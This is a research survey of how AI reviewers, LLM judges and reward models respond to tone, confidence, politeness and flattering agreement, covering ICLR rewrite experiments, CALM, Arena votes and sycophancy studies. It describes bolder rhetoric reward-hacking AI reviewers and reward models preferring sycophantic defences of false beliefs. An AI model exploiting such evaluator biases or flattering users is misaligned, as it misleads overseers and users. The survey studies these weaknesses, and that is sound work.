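Tone can also vary without any emotion, as when a scientist presents the same finding boldly or modestly. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, tested the effect of such differences on 120 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. They took 20 papers from each of six bands of human ratings, so that weak and strong papers were equally common. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each rewrote every paper in full 12 times, each time changing one of six style features in one of two directions. Five AI reviewers gave the originals and the 2,880 rewrites an overall rating on the conference's scale, which goes up to 10.

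The table shows the average change in rating compared with the original paper.

| Feature that the rewrite changed | Bolder or more elaborate | More modest or plainer |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favourable comparisons in the results | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Confidence of the claims, including novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Prominence of the contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 |
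| Formality of technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Complexity of words and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 |

The reviewers raised their ratings for confidence and lowered them for modesty, while complex language made almost no difference. Ratings changed much more than average with some combinations of rewriter, reviewer and prompt. More emphasis on favourable results raised the rating by up to 0.93, and more cautious claims about novelty lowered it by up to 0.73. Li and colleagues treat a rating of 6 or more as a weak vote to accept. Versions that stressed a paper's favourable results reached that rating 13 percentage points more often than versions that played them down.

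As with the typed decision models, wording affected judgements of substance. The reviewers also rated each paper's soundness, presentation and contribution. Confident claims and emphasis on evidence changed the soundness and contribution ratings more than the presentation rating.

Li and colleagues also tried a stricter prompt, in which they required concrete evidence for high ratings and told reviewers not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. The average rating of the rewritten papers fell from 6.30 to 4.93, but the reviewers remained just as sensitive to wording. For emphasis on favourable results, the gap between the bolder and the more modest version grew from 0.46 to 0.72 points, but the strict prompt didn't consistently strengthen or weaken the effects across all the features.

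Bolder wording didn't always raise scores. Claude Sonnet 5 scored rewritten papers about 0.2 points lower than the originals on average, across bold and modest versions. Making all six features bolder at once raised scores under the standard prompt by 0.29 points when Claude Opus 4.8 did the rewriting, but by only 0.02 when GPT-5.5 did. Papers that a reviewer had first rated 8 or higher tended to lose points whether the rewrite was bolder or more modest. Part of that loss is probably statistical, because a rating near the top of the scale has more room to fall than to rise, and an unusually generous first rating is unlikely to recur.

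Confidence helped these papers while anger hurt the answers in CALM, so model judges don't simply favour gentle wording. But a bold claim about one's own results is different from a blunt reply to a user. The comparison also doesn't isolate tone, because the rewriters could change captions, tables and the interpretation of results. Their prompt required them to preserve the scientific meaning, but the automatic checks covered only items such as citations, labels and formulas. Cautious wording also usually signals that the authors are less sure of a claim, so a reviewer that lowers the rating of a cautious paper may be responding to that doubt and not to the style.

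## Is the judge punishing tone, or an answer that has become worse?

Emotional rewrites raise the same doubt as cautious papers, because changing an answer's wording may also change its substance. If the angry version is a worse answer, the judge is right to reject it.

Three things could lower the grade. GPT-4-Turbo may have made the answer harder to follow when it added the emotion. The answer may be as clear as before but less helpful, because users don't want an assistant that snaps at them, in which case the lower grade is correct. Or the judge may have learned to give emotional wording lower grades, whatever its effect on the reader. All of these could be true, but they predict different results.

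| Cause of the lower grade | Cheerful answers | Sad and fearful answers | People who read the same pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost clarity | Lose if the rewrite is muddled | Lose if the rewrite is muddled | Reject the muddled rewrites |
| Rudeness | Do about as well as before | Lose much less often than angry ones | Reject mainly the angry rewrites |
| Dislike of emotional wording | Lose | Lose about as often as angry ones | Often still choose the better answer |

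### An angry sum about two cars

In one GSM8K question, a blue car costs 100 dollars, a red car costs 40% less, and the task is to find their total price. The angry rewrite, which Lukassen and colleagues reprint, correctly subtracts 40 dollars to get 60 for the red car, then adds the two prices to get 160. But it also implies that the user is slow, calls the discount ridiculous and closes with "end of story". By a rough count, 24 of its 56 words contribute nothing to the calculation.

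The filler matters because the rewriting prompt required GPT-4-Turbo to keep the original length. If it did, the taunts replaced words that could have explained a step. The solution to a competition problem from MATH may need those words, even though a three-step sum is clear without them.

The rewrite is also casual ("Add 'em up"), and casual language is often what made the worse answer worse. Lukassen and colleagues reprint one worse answer that works out the price of a pen in slang and ends with "dude", and another that compares an arithmetic sequence to hopscotch. A third is too formal instead, calling a longer walk an "elongated duration of ambulation". The better answer's main advantages were clarity and coherence, so rewriting its textbook prose as a rant removes some of its lead.

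The students who checked CALM's rewrites confirmed the tone and the facts but not the clarity. Lukassen and colleagues did no human checks of their own and concede that only equally clear rewrites could show how much of the penalty comes from tone. *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* has a similar problem. It varied the politeness of the prompt, not the answer, and its rude prompts also changed the instructions about how much to explain.

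### Padding and nonsense as yardsticks

The padding test in the 2026 rerun helps show how much harm lost clarity could do. In one example, a padded answer takes six sentences to work out the price of a pen, while the original took three. The median 2026 LLM judge still chose the better answer 85% of the time. Filler alone therefore does an answer fairly little harm, but padding leaves the original explanation in place, and a rewrite of fixed length may remove part of it.

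In the other test, GPT-4-Turbo replaced the better answer's reasoning with nonsense but kept the correct result. One answer derives the price of a magazine from a riddle of the Sphinx and the number of unicorn horns in a fairy tale. The median 2026 LLM judge changed 93% of its verdicts when the reasoning became nonsense and 80% when the tone became angry, which is surprisingly close.

Changed verdicts are a crude measure of harm, though, because a forced choice doesn't show whether an answer lost narrowly or clearly. The probabilities from the typed decision models give a finer measure. The median drop in the better answer's probability of winning was 0.06 for padding, 0.47 for anger and 0.83 for nonsense. If lost clarity explained the whole penalty for anger, an angry rewrite would have to damage the answer more than half as much as replacing its reasoning with nonsense. The rewrite about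 the two cars is nowhere near that bad. Some of the others may be, but it seems unlikely that most are.

### Cheerful answers lose too

When the better answer was cheerful, the median 2026 LLM judge kept only 56% of its verdicts. Rudeness can't explain this loss, but the rewriting may have muddled the answers, and judges may penalize emotion of any kind. Padding did so little harm that a penalty for emotion is probably a large part of the explanation.

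The median judge kept only 20% of its verdicts when the better answer was angry, 36 percentage points less than when it was cheerful. That difference is a rough estimate of what negativity adds, and the other 44 points of the drop would then come from emotion or rewording in general. This split assumes that GPT-4-Turbo muddled the angry answers no more than the cheerful ones and made both equally emotional, and nobody has checked either assumption. But the difference isn't due to one unusual judge, since every judge kept at least 45% of its verdicts when the better answer was cheerful and at most 23% when it was angry.

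An RR of 0.56 is also close to what we would expect if cheerfulness only cancelled the better answer's advantage, making the two answers about equal in quality. Anger had a larger effect, since the angry answers lost about four times out of five to rivals that GPT-4-Turbo had deliberately made unclear. Something about the angry answers must have counted heavily against them.

Insults can't be the main reason the judge penalizes negative tone, because sadness and fear counted against the better answer about as much as anger did, and an answer can sound sad or frightened without insulting anyone. A stronger defense of the judge is that the emotion is out of place. It is odd for a tutor to dread adding up the price of two cars, and a judge might reasonably consider that oddness unhelpful.

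A rude or odd answer is no less accurate, however, and the typed decision models lowered its accuracy grade almost as much as its helpfulness grade. This could reflect a general dislike that colours every judgement, but these models hardly separate the criteria in other tests either. When Lukassen and colleagues told them that a majority preferred an answer, its probability of winning rose by 0.09 to 0.10 on all six criteria, from accuracy to creativity. The models may simply have given one overall impression six times. The accuracy grades are wrong either way, but they are weak evidence of why the models marked these answers down.

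### Why some rewrites sway every judge

Lukassen and colleagues also looked at which prompts change verdicts. They fitted a statistical model in which each judge has its own general tendency to change verdicts and each prompt has an effect that all LLM judges from 2026 share. If σ² is the variance of the prompt effects, then

share of variation due to the prompt = σ² / (σ² + π²/3).

The term π²/3, about 3.29, is the variance that this kind of model assigns to everything else. For the tone test, the prompt's share was 90%, which implies a σ of about 5.4. With a σ that large, some rewrites sway almost every judge and others almost none. If an average prompt changes a judge's verdict half the time, a prompt one σ above the average would change it 99.6% of the time, and a prompt one σ below it 0.4%.

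This could mean that GPT-4-Turbo made some answers worse and not others, or that some items are hard for any model to judge, for example because the two answers were nearly equal from the start. Lukassen and colleagues mention both possibilities and say that only human judgements of the same items could tell them apart. A third possibility is that some rewrites are angrier or sadder than others, which would produce the same pattern even if every rewrite were clear.

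The prompt's 90% share is also less impressive than it looks, because the statistical model has no separate terms for the tone or for which answer carries it, so both count as part of the prompt. Half of the prompts make the worse answer emotional, and the 2026 LLM judges change only about 1.5% of their verdicts on those, compared with about 69% when the better answer is emotional. This difference alone would give the prompt a share of roughly 65%, even if all rewrites of the better answer were equally good.

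Judges agree on particular rewrites more than a shared general reaction to each tone would explain, but only moderately. When one 2026 LLM judge changed its verdict on a tone prompt, another changed its own 81% of the time, compared with 10% when the first kept its verdict. By a rough calculation, those figures would be about 72% and 16% if the judges shared only their general reaction to each tone on each answer. The typed decision models give cleaner evidence. For each question, Lukassen and colleagues averaged a model's reactions over all the rewrites, so that nearly every question had the same mix of tones. The averages of two models still had a mean correlation of 0.57, the highest in any of the tests. Some questions produce rewrites that all these models dislike, but the correlation can't show whether the rewrites are unclear, unusually emotional or attached to a close pair.

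Human readers could settle much of this by rating each rewrite for clarity while ignoring its tone. If the rewrites that sway every judge were the least clear, the evidence for a bias would be weaker. An easier experiment would leave the better answer unchanged and put one angry sentence before it in one version and a neutral sentence of the same length in the other. Any difference in verdicts would then have to come from the added sentence.

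### Tone against correctness

Both answers in CALM's pairs are meant to be correct, so the tone results don't show that a polite wrong answer beats a rude right one. *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* (Datta and Baitalik, 2026) ran a similar contest with confidence in place of politeness. It used 320 short factual questions in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English). Each question had a right and a wrong answer, each written in a confident version and a hedged one with phrases such as "I think" or "probably". The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, saw the official answer and picked the more correct of two answers or declared a tie.

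| Pair of answers | Confident answer wins | Hedged answer wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged and correct against confident and wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

GPT-4o-mini nearly always preferred the more confident of two correct answers, even though it could have declared a tie, but it almost never chose a wrong answer over a correct one because it sounded more confident. If emotional tone works the same way, the large penalty in CALM would appear only between answers of similar quality, and a rude correct answer would still beat a polite wrong one. That is plausible but far from certain. GPT-4o-mini only had to compare each answer with an official one, which most judges of chatbots don't have. Hedging is also much milder than an insult.

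Removing "I think" made the confident answers blunter without making them emotional, and the judge clearly favored them. Blunt answers may therefore escape the penalty for emotion, at least when the question has a short factual answer. But a judge could reward leaving out a hedge and still penalize leaving out a thank-you or an apology.

Datta and Baitalik also nearly reported a penalty that came mostly from flaws in their own test sentences. In a pilot with 80 items, the judge graded answers one at a time and accepted 95% of the correct confident answers but only 60% of the correct hedged ones. Some of the Hindi sentences were unnatural or ambiguous, so the judge could have misread them. After the researchers repaired the sentences and enlarged the test, the judge accepted 99.8% of the confident answers and 99.9% of the hedged ones. It still preferred confident answers in pairwise comparisons.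 CALM's emotional rewrites have not been repaired in this way, and doing so might well reduce the penalty without removing it.

### How people react to tone

Human preferences are the natural baseline for a judge that stands in for users. Chatbot Arena, a website, collects them by having visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. LMSYS (2024) adjusted the site's leaderboard for length and formatting, which moved GPT-4o-mini below most of the leading models and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In April 2025, LMArena's blog post *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and tone to the adjustment.

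Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the answers into five classes, from very positive (enthusiastic, very cheerful) through neutral (calm, factual) to very negative (angry, sarcastic, clearly critical). The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to the votes. In outline, it extends the Bradley-Terry formula with terms for style:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(s_A − s_B + Σ c_k × d_k)

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two chatbots, d_k is the difference between their answers in style feature k, and c_k is that feature's coefficient. A positive coefficient means voters favour the feature when the chatbots are otherwise equally strong. The coefficients depend on how each feature is scaled, so their signs and order are more informative than their exact sizes.

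| Tone of the answer | Coefficient, adjusted for length and formatting | Coefficient without that adjustment | Wins against a neutral answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 0.029 | 0.042 | 64% |
| Positive | 0.015 | 0.026 | 59% |
| Neutral | −0.026 | −0.046 | – |
| Negative | −0.043 | −0.052 | 36% |
| Very negative | −0.003 | 0.001 | 54% |

Voters liked warm answers, disliked mildly negative ones, and weren't keen on neutral ones. Adjusting for tone lowered the rankings of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, both expressive in style, and raised the ranking of the more subdued Claude 3.7.

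Very negative answers did surprisingly well, beating neutral ones 54% of the time and negative ones 65% of the time. Arena (formerly LMArena) suspects that some users had asked for negativity, with prompts such as "Roast me". The post's example of a very negative answer suggests another reason. A user asks when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and the chatbot replies that this never happened and that the question is nonsense. The reply is blunt and critical but not angry, and it is correct. Voters who preferred such an answer to a polite but made-up one were rewarding its content.

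By contrast, the example of a merely negative answer is wrong. It responds to a riddle about a girl called Sally by telling the user off for an unnecessary detail, then concludes that Sally has seven sisters, when she has one. If many answers in this class are wrong as well as grumpy, some of their losses are not due to tone. LMArena acknowledges that the data are observational and that a positive tone may correlate with better answers.

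Machine labels add some uncertainty too. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), a language model's politeness labels matched human ones on 91% of 43 rewritten messages but on only 70% of 135 comments about performances such as recitals. The model recognised all 31 blunt comments but only 1 of the 14 with veiled criticism, though the human labellers had the advantage of knowing what the speaker really thought. If Gemini has the same weakness, Arena's negative classes contain mostly open criticism, and politely phrased criticism is among the neutral and positive answers.

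Even so, the votes suggest that the judges' reaction to cheerfulness doesn't reflect what users want. Arena's voters preferred very positive answers to neutral ones, while CALM's judges often abandoned the better answer once it sounded cheerful. Voters and judges both tended to reject negative answers, but the judges did so more strongly. A neutral answer beat a negative one in 64% of Arena's votes, while the 2026 LLM judges rejected the better answer about 80% of the time when it was angry. These figures come from different questions and answers, and a "mildly critical" answer is much less emotional than CALM's melodramatic ones. The comparison therefore suggests that the judges exaggerate a real human preference, but it can't establish by how much.

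### When a lower grade is fair

Suppose a customer asks a shop's support chatbot where her parcel is. One answer gives the delivery date, and another gives the same date after remarking that she could have read her email. The judge should prefer the polite answer, because the shop wants her to come back and courtesy is part of the service. Lukassen and colleagues note that tone may also matter more when a judge stands in for human perception, for example when it rates how helpful an explanation is to a lay reader.

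Even when it is fair to penalise a blunt tone, a polite answer that gives the wrong delivery date should lose to a blunt one that gives the right date. The size of the penalty also matters when developers use probabilities or scores as rewards. If 64% of customers prefer the polite version, a typed decision model that gives it a probability of 0.95 favours the right answer but overstates the difference.

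CALM's school questions fall somewhere in between. Helpfulness could justify a judge's preference for the calmer of two correct explanations for a pupil, but it can't justify a lower accuracy grade for an answer whose facts haven't changed.

Tone should not affect a proof's grade. A proof is valid if every step follows from what came before, and an insult between two steps doesn't break the argument. If a rant has replaced a step, the judge should deduct marks for the missing step, as it should in a polite proof. Two complete proofs deserve a tie, but if the prompt forbids ties, the judge has to find some other difference, and tone is an easy one to find. One such verdict does little harm, but on a benchmark with hundreds of proofs, a system that writes irritably could rank well below a more polite one that is equally good at mathematics.

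## Do reward models score polite and warm answers higher?

Reward models don't always score warmer answers higher. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had six model judges, two of them reward models, choose between warm and coldly formal versions of the same answers, and the judges tended to prefer the formal ones. Reward models trained on human votes do seem to score polite answers slightly higher, but the evidence is only a correlation.

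The large tone penalties in CALM come from LLM judges and typed decision models. Lukassen and colleagues left reward models out of their 2026 rerun, and reward models may not show the same penalties. They could react to tone more or less strongly, depending on the preferences they were trained on. Their scores are also harder to explain. Claude called the angry answer about the dictionary condescending, but a reward model would only have returned a lower score. To find out why, a researcher has to change the answer and score it again.

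### Measuring a tone penalty in scores

The basic test is a subtraction. If s(x, y) is the score of answer y to question x, and y′ is the same answer in another tone, then

tone penalty = s(x, y) − s(x, y′).

Reward models avoid two problems of pairwise judging. They score each answer separately, so the order of the answers can't matter. They also give the same text the same score every time, apart from tiny rounding differences, so there is no chance variation to subtract.

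The remaining problem is the scale. Under the plain Bradley-Terry formula, a loss of 0.5 always means the same change in the odds of winning, but developers often modify the training. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, for example, added a term that keeps scores centred and, for one dataset, another that takes into account how strongly users preferred an answer. Such changes can stretch or shrink the scores, so a researcher needs a yardstick from the same model. A natural one is the usual gap between a good and a bad answer:

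relative penalty = average tone penalty / average of [s(x, good answer) − s(x, bad answer)].

Suppose one reward model takes 0.5 points off angry answers and scores good answers 2 points above bad ones, while a second takes off 3 points and scores good answers 20 points above bad ones. The penalty for anger is 25% of the gap between good and bad answers in the first model and 15% in the second, so tone counts for less in the second model even though it takes off more points.

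Including a neutral rewording makes the test fairer because it separates the effect of anger from the effect of rewording. If an answer scores 2.0, a neutral rewording scores 1.8 and an angry rewording scores 1.1, then the angry version loses 0.9 points. Of those, 0.2 are due to the rewording and 0.7 to the anger.

### Warm answers against formal ones

Ghate and colleagues looked at choices between answers instead of score gaps, but they varied tone while trying to hold content fixed. They took 24 questions about values, such as whether family is important, from PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people rated chatbots' answers. They had GPT-4o write two answers with opposing views to each question. They had each answer rewritten in contrasting styles: long or short, hard or easy to read, confident or hesitant, and warm or cold.

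The prompt for the warm version specifies empathy, encouragement and hopeful framing, while the one for the cold version specifies clinical, bureaucratic language without emotion. Three annotators checked 200 of the answers and found nearly all acceptable, both in style and in the view they expressed.

When four LLM judges (GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) and two Skywork reward models chose between answers with no information about the user, they tended to favour longer, colder and harder-to-read versions. Ghate and colleagues first attribute the preference for cold answers to all six models, but later call it significant only for some, so it is probably weak in the others.

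The cold answers in this test were still clearly positive in tone, not rude. A program that rates the sentiment of text from −1 to 1 gave them an average of 0.701, compared with 0.971 for the warm answers. The test therefore shows that an answer can win without being warm, but it can't show whether a reward model would penalize anger.

Blunt answers usually lack courtesies and are usually short, and the results also help to separate the effects of the two. Most of the judges marked down short answers but not cold ones, so a blunt answer may lose more for being short than for its manner. (Gemini 2.5 Flash was an exception and preferred short answers.) The penalty for short answers may be partly fair, because the judges may have rewarded the additional content in the long ones. The short versions averaged 49 words and the long ones 218, and the prompt for the long version asked for extra examples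 and background.

The preference for cold answers may also reflect a preference for learned-sounding prose. Ghate and colleagues treat warmth and reading difficulty as independent, but the prompts for cold and for difficult text both ask for a formal register, so a judge that scores such prose higher would favour both. Length is a less likely explanation, because sympathy and encouragement usually make an answer longer, which should have helped the warm versions with most of these judges.

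Chatbot Arena's voters, by contrast, preferred positive answers to neutral ones. The questions may explain part of the difference. Arena's users ask about anything, while many of Ghate and colleagues' questions concern contested subjects such as religion, abortion and immigration, where an "extremely warm, positive, and caring" answer can seem out of place. Ghate and colleagues suggest another cause, that the example answers used to train language models mostly have a professional, formal tone.

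### When the user asks for warmth

EVALUESTEER mainly tests whether a judge follows a user's stated wishes. Ghate and colleagues paired 18 sets of values, taken from a large international survey, with each of the 16 combinations of the four styles to create 288 imaginary users. The judge reads a user's profile, a question and two answers, then must pick the answer the user would prefer. Half of the users want warmth and half want cold formality, so a judge that always chose the cold answer would be right about half the time.

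Telling the judges either the user's values or the user's preferred style raised their accuracy by about 12% on average. The best judge reached about 75% with the full profile, which contains roughly 200 statements about values and four about style. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was above 99%, partly because the researchers kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly with those statements alone. The judges could evidently recognise what a user wanted but often failed to find it in a long profile. Warmth was the hardest style to follow, with accuracy about 3% lower than for the others. Telling a judge that the user wants warmth can therefore change its verdict, but does not do so reliably.

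The judges also tended to favour style over content when the two conflicted. In one test, they chose between an answer that expressed the user's values in the wrong style and one that had the right style but fitted those values less well. They had no instructions about which mattered more. All six favoured the right style, by an average of 33 percentage points. If that figure is the difference between the two shares, they chose the answer with the right style about 66% of the time and the other about 34%. The gap was largest, at 46.6 points, for a Skywork reward model.

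The judges still favoured style when the profile had four statements of each kind, so the long list of values didn't cause this. Developers who tell a reward model that their users like warmth should therefore check that it doesn't start choosing warm answers with the wrong content.

### How courtesy can become a shortcut

A reward model can learn to score courteous answers higher even when its raters don't care about courtesy. Suppose every training pair has one correct and one incorrect answer, and the raters always choose the correct one. Suppose also that most of the correct answers come from a strong chatbot that is also courteous, so the correct answer is the more courteous one in 70% of the pairs.

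A reward model that can detect the errors can predict every label from factual accuracy, so courtesy doesn't improve its predictions. But courtesy is the best predictor available to a model that can't detect them. If the courteous answer is preferred in 70% of pairs, such a model minimizes its Bradley-Terry training loss by scoring that answer ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85 higher.

Both models learned from the same data, in which courtesy correlated with the raters' choices. Removing the courtesies from a correct answer doesn't change its score in the model that checks facts, but lowers it by 0.85 in the other. The correlation shows that a reward model could have learned to use courtesy as a shortcut, but showing that it did requires a controlled change of tone.

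Reward models have many chances to learn such shortcuts from real preference data. The first answers in PRISM's conversations come from 21 chatbots, and Verhoeven and colleagues found that the chatbot's identity was the strongest predictor of how their reward models performed on PRISM. The reward models' input didn't include the chatbots' names, so the models must have picked up something in the text. If the most popular chatbots are also the most courteous, a reward model could learn to score courtesy higher even though people preferred those chatbots for other strengths.

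### Politeness in models trained on human votes

Verhoeven and colleagues looked for shortcuts by comparing how reward models treat pairs they have trained on and pairs they haven't. They used about 58,000 pairs from PRISM and 137,000 from Community Alignment, a dataset in which users choose among four answers from the same language model. For each dataset, they trained 25 reward models on different selections of users, so that every pair was in the training data of 20 models and new to the other five. This gives three measures for each pair:

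- Training memorisation (TM) is the average probability that the 20 models trained on the pair give to the answer the user chose.
- Testing generalisation (TG) is the same average for the five models that never saw the pair.
- Counterfactual memorisation (CM) is TM − TG. If TM is 0.9 and TG is 0.6, training on the pair added 0.3.

The researchers then had software label 84 features of each answer, including its politeness, 28 emotions and 23 dialogue acts. A dialogue act is what a sentence does, such as apologising or complaining. The software identified it from the answer's first sentence. For each pair, the researchers subtracted the rejected answer's features from the chosen answer's and trained a small neural network to predict TM, TG and CM from the differences. They used SHAP, a standard method, to divide each prediction into contributions from individual features.

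The most useful result for tone is a feature's slope for TG. A positive slope means that the reward models predict the user's choice better on new pairs when the chosen answer has more of the feature, as would happen if the models scored the feature higher. The slopes aren't in points of reward, so their signs and relative sizes matter more than their exact values.

Politeness had a slope of +0.10 in Community Alignment and impoliteness had a slope of −0.05 in PRISM, which suggests a mild preference for polite answers in both datasets. Both slopes were closer to zero for pairs in the training data, at +0.06 and −0.01. This is consistent with the models using politeness as a shortcut. They may have memorised the exceptions in their training data but fall back on politeness when a pair is new. Verhoeven and colleagues describe the same pattern, but much stronger, for longer and more complex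 answers. In PRISM, length and complexity together contributed an average of 0.36 to TG, compared with 0.05 for politeness.

More specific features give a less tidy picture.

| Feature of the chosen answer | Slope for TG, PRISM | Slope for TG, Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Apology | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| Appreciation | −0.06 | −0.10 |
| Thanking | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Approval | +0.06 | −0.04 |
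| Disapproval | +0.04 | −0.04 |

An appreciative opening counted against an answer in both datasets, so the reward models don't reward every kind of courtesy. They may favour considerate wording throughout an answer but not an opening compliment that delays the useful part.

The result for apologies may have little to do with tone. Chatbots often apologise when they refuse a request, and PRISM's reward models strongly favoured answers that did what the user asked. In Community Alignment, where almost no pairs differed in whether the chatbot refused, apologies made no difference. The analysis includes refusals as a separate feature, but it may not completely separate the effect of apologies from that of refusals.

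The effects of approval, disapproval and anger each change sign between the two datasets. When the chosen answer in PRISM sounded angrier, the models were less likely to predict the choice (a correlation of −0.93 between anger and its contribution to the prediction), but in Community Alignment they were slightly more likely to (+0.45). These figures don't support a general penalty for negative emotion, but they aren't strong evidence against one either, because chatbots rarely sound furious. The software mostly measured faint traces of anger in calm answers, whereas CALM's rewrites are openly angry.

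Verhoeven and colleagues stress that their results are associations, not causal effects. Their reward models are small (1 billion parameters) and matched users' choices in only 63% of the pairs in PRISM and 69% in Community Alignment. A check with a 3-billion-parameter model led to the same conclusions, but much larger reward models could treat tone differently.

### Scores for single words

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used single-token answers instead of rewritten ones. A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol. Ten publicly available reward models each scored every token in their vocabulary, roughly 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

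The smallest of the ten models gave "LOVE" 4.56, "JOY" 3.92 and "massacres" −9.31. The low score for "massacres" isn't a tone penalty, because the word is a terrible answer to the question. Changing the sentiment of a one-word answer also changes its content. Capitalisation is the closest thing to a change of manner, and its effects were small and inconsistent. "LOVE" scored over 0.2 points more than "love", but "WONDER" scored slightly less than "wonder".

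The models also distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones, but the reverse was true when the question was worded negatively. This doesn't show that positive words score higher, but it suggests that a reward model's reaction to an emotional word depends on the question. A sad reply to a bereaved user might score higher than a sad reply to a maths problem, though someone would have to test that with full answers.

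Christian and colleagues found large differences between the ten models, even between models from the same developer. This makes it risky to generalise from the two Skywork reward models in EVALUESTEER, or from any single reward model.

Some of the lowest-scoring words show how a shortcut could lower the scores of blunt answers. The smallest model gave "pathologist" −9.25, almost as low as "killers" at −9.31, although a pathologist does nothing wrong. Several models also gave low scores to words for groups such as Jewish, Black and gay people. Christian and colleagues suspect this is a side effect of training reward models to reject harmful answers. If the rejected answers in the training data often insult these groups, a model can learn to mark down any mention of them. Similarly, if raters often reject abusive answers, a reward model could learn to mark down harsh words even in a correct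 answer that insults nobody.

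## Does honest criticism lose to flattering agreement?

A correction usually beats flattering agreement if it explains the error, but usually loses if it is curt. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, using the reward model that Anthropic used to train its chatbot Claude 2. The model scored a persuasive defence of a user's false belief above a one-line correction 95% of the time, but it usually scored a paragraph explaining the error above the defence.

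To test how judges score criticism, researchers have to change an answer's content, which can easily change its length, warmth and usefulness too. If the flattering answer wins, those differences may explain the result.

### Agreement and truth in human choices

Sharma and colleagues began with choices that people had already made. In hh-rlhf, a public dataset from Anthropic, crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two answers. The researchers took 15,000 of these pairs and had GPT-4 compare the answers on 23 features, such as which one was more truthful, polite, empathetic or concise, and which one agreed better with the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression to the crowdworkers' choices:

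P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(Σ α_i × φ_i)

Here φ_i is +1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight α_i measures how much the feature matters. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the gap between the two scores split into contributions from each feature. The researchers assumed that each weight was probably close to zero and equally likely to be positive or negative, so only clear evidence would give a feature a large weight.

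Using the 23 features, the regression correctly predicted 71.3% of the crowdworkers' choices in pairs it wasn't trained on. A 52-billion-parameter reward model, trained on the same data and given the full text, was about as accurate, at about 72%.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was one of the best predictors of which answer won. It stayed near the top when the researchers left out parts of the data or individual features, although an authoritative manner was sometimes a better predictor. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win.

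None of these effects was large. A single feature changed the probability of winning by at most about 6 percentage points, from 50% to 56%, which corresponds to a weight of ln(0.56 / 0.44) ≈ 0.24. Suppose agreement has this weight and truthfulness has a weight of 0.20 (the second figure is invented). A true answer that contradicts the user then beats a false one that agrees with them 49% of the time, because sigmoid(0.20 − 0.24) ≈ 0.49. If the true answer is also more informative and better supported, and each of those adds 0.10, it wins 54% of the time. If it is less informative and less well supported, it wins only 44% of the time. Whether a correction beats agreement can therefore depend on how informative and well supported it is.

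The regression can distinguish agreement from a warm tone, to the extent that GPT-4's labels are accurate, because politeness, empathy and friendliness are separate features. It still shows only a correlation in existing data, so Sharma and colleagues wrote their own pairs to test the preference directly.

### One-line corrections and full explanations

The researchers collected 266 misconceptions, about half of them from TruthfulQA (a set of questions that people often get wrong) and a podcast that debunks health fads. GPT-4 suggested the rest, and one of the researchers checked them. In each test, a user states the misconception as a belief and asks for a comment. The reward model then scores three kinds of answer:

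- A curt correction, such as "I don't think that's right." People wrote three versions, and the test used whichever one the reward model scored highest.
- An explained correction, a paragraph by a language model that refutes the belief.
- A sycophantic answer, a paragraph by the same language model that argues for the belief. The prompt called for subtle deception and warned against obvious falsehoods.

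The 95% figure comes from comparing the curt correction with the sycophantic answer. It is weak evidence that judges penalize criticism, because the correction was also far shorter and gave no reasons. A user who believes that cracking his knuckles causes arthritis learns very little from "That seems wrong to me", so a judge could mark it down for being unhelpful.

The comparison between the two paragraphs is fairer. The explained correction usually won, but on the hardest misconceptions the reward model scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Neither prompt asked for warmth or praise, so a difference in friendliness probably isn't the reason. But the sycophantic answers had an advantage. For each misconception, the language model wrote 4,096 of them, and a related reward model picked the best. The corrections weren't selected this way. Sharma and colleagues did this to test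 how well judges resist the kind of falsehood that a very capable flatterer might write.

### Deference or ignorance?

A judge can choose the wrong paragraph because it defers to the user or because it doesn't know the facts. Ignorance is a serious possibility at the hardest level because of how Sharma and colleagues measured difficulty. They asked Claude 2 how likely each misconception was to be true and sorted the list into eight levels by its answers. Claude 2 gave 76% of the misconceptions a probability below 1%, which covers roughly the six easiest levels, since the levels are about equal in size. At the hardest level, which includes the beliefs that Georgia grows the most peaches in the United States and that the sun looks yellow from space, Claude 2 was much less sure that the misconceptions were false. A reward model with similar knowledge could choose a persuasive but false paragraph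 at that level whatever the user believed. Sharma and colleagues also warn that a few of their misconceptions may be true.

Human raters showed the same pattern. Five crowdworkers judged each pair of paragraphs without looking anything up. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters had not stated the beliefs themselves, so their mistakes show that good writing can persuade people of a falsehood even when they aren't being told that they are right.

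Changing the reward model's input helps to separate the two causes. Sharma and colleagues placed a short exchange before the conversation, in which the user admits that his beliefs may be wrong and asks for "a clear, polite correction", and the assistant agrees. The exchange contains no facts about peaches or the sun, so if it makes the reward model choose truthful answers more often, the model must have been able to identify the truthful answer in some cases where it originally chose the agreeable one.

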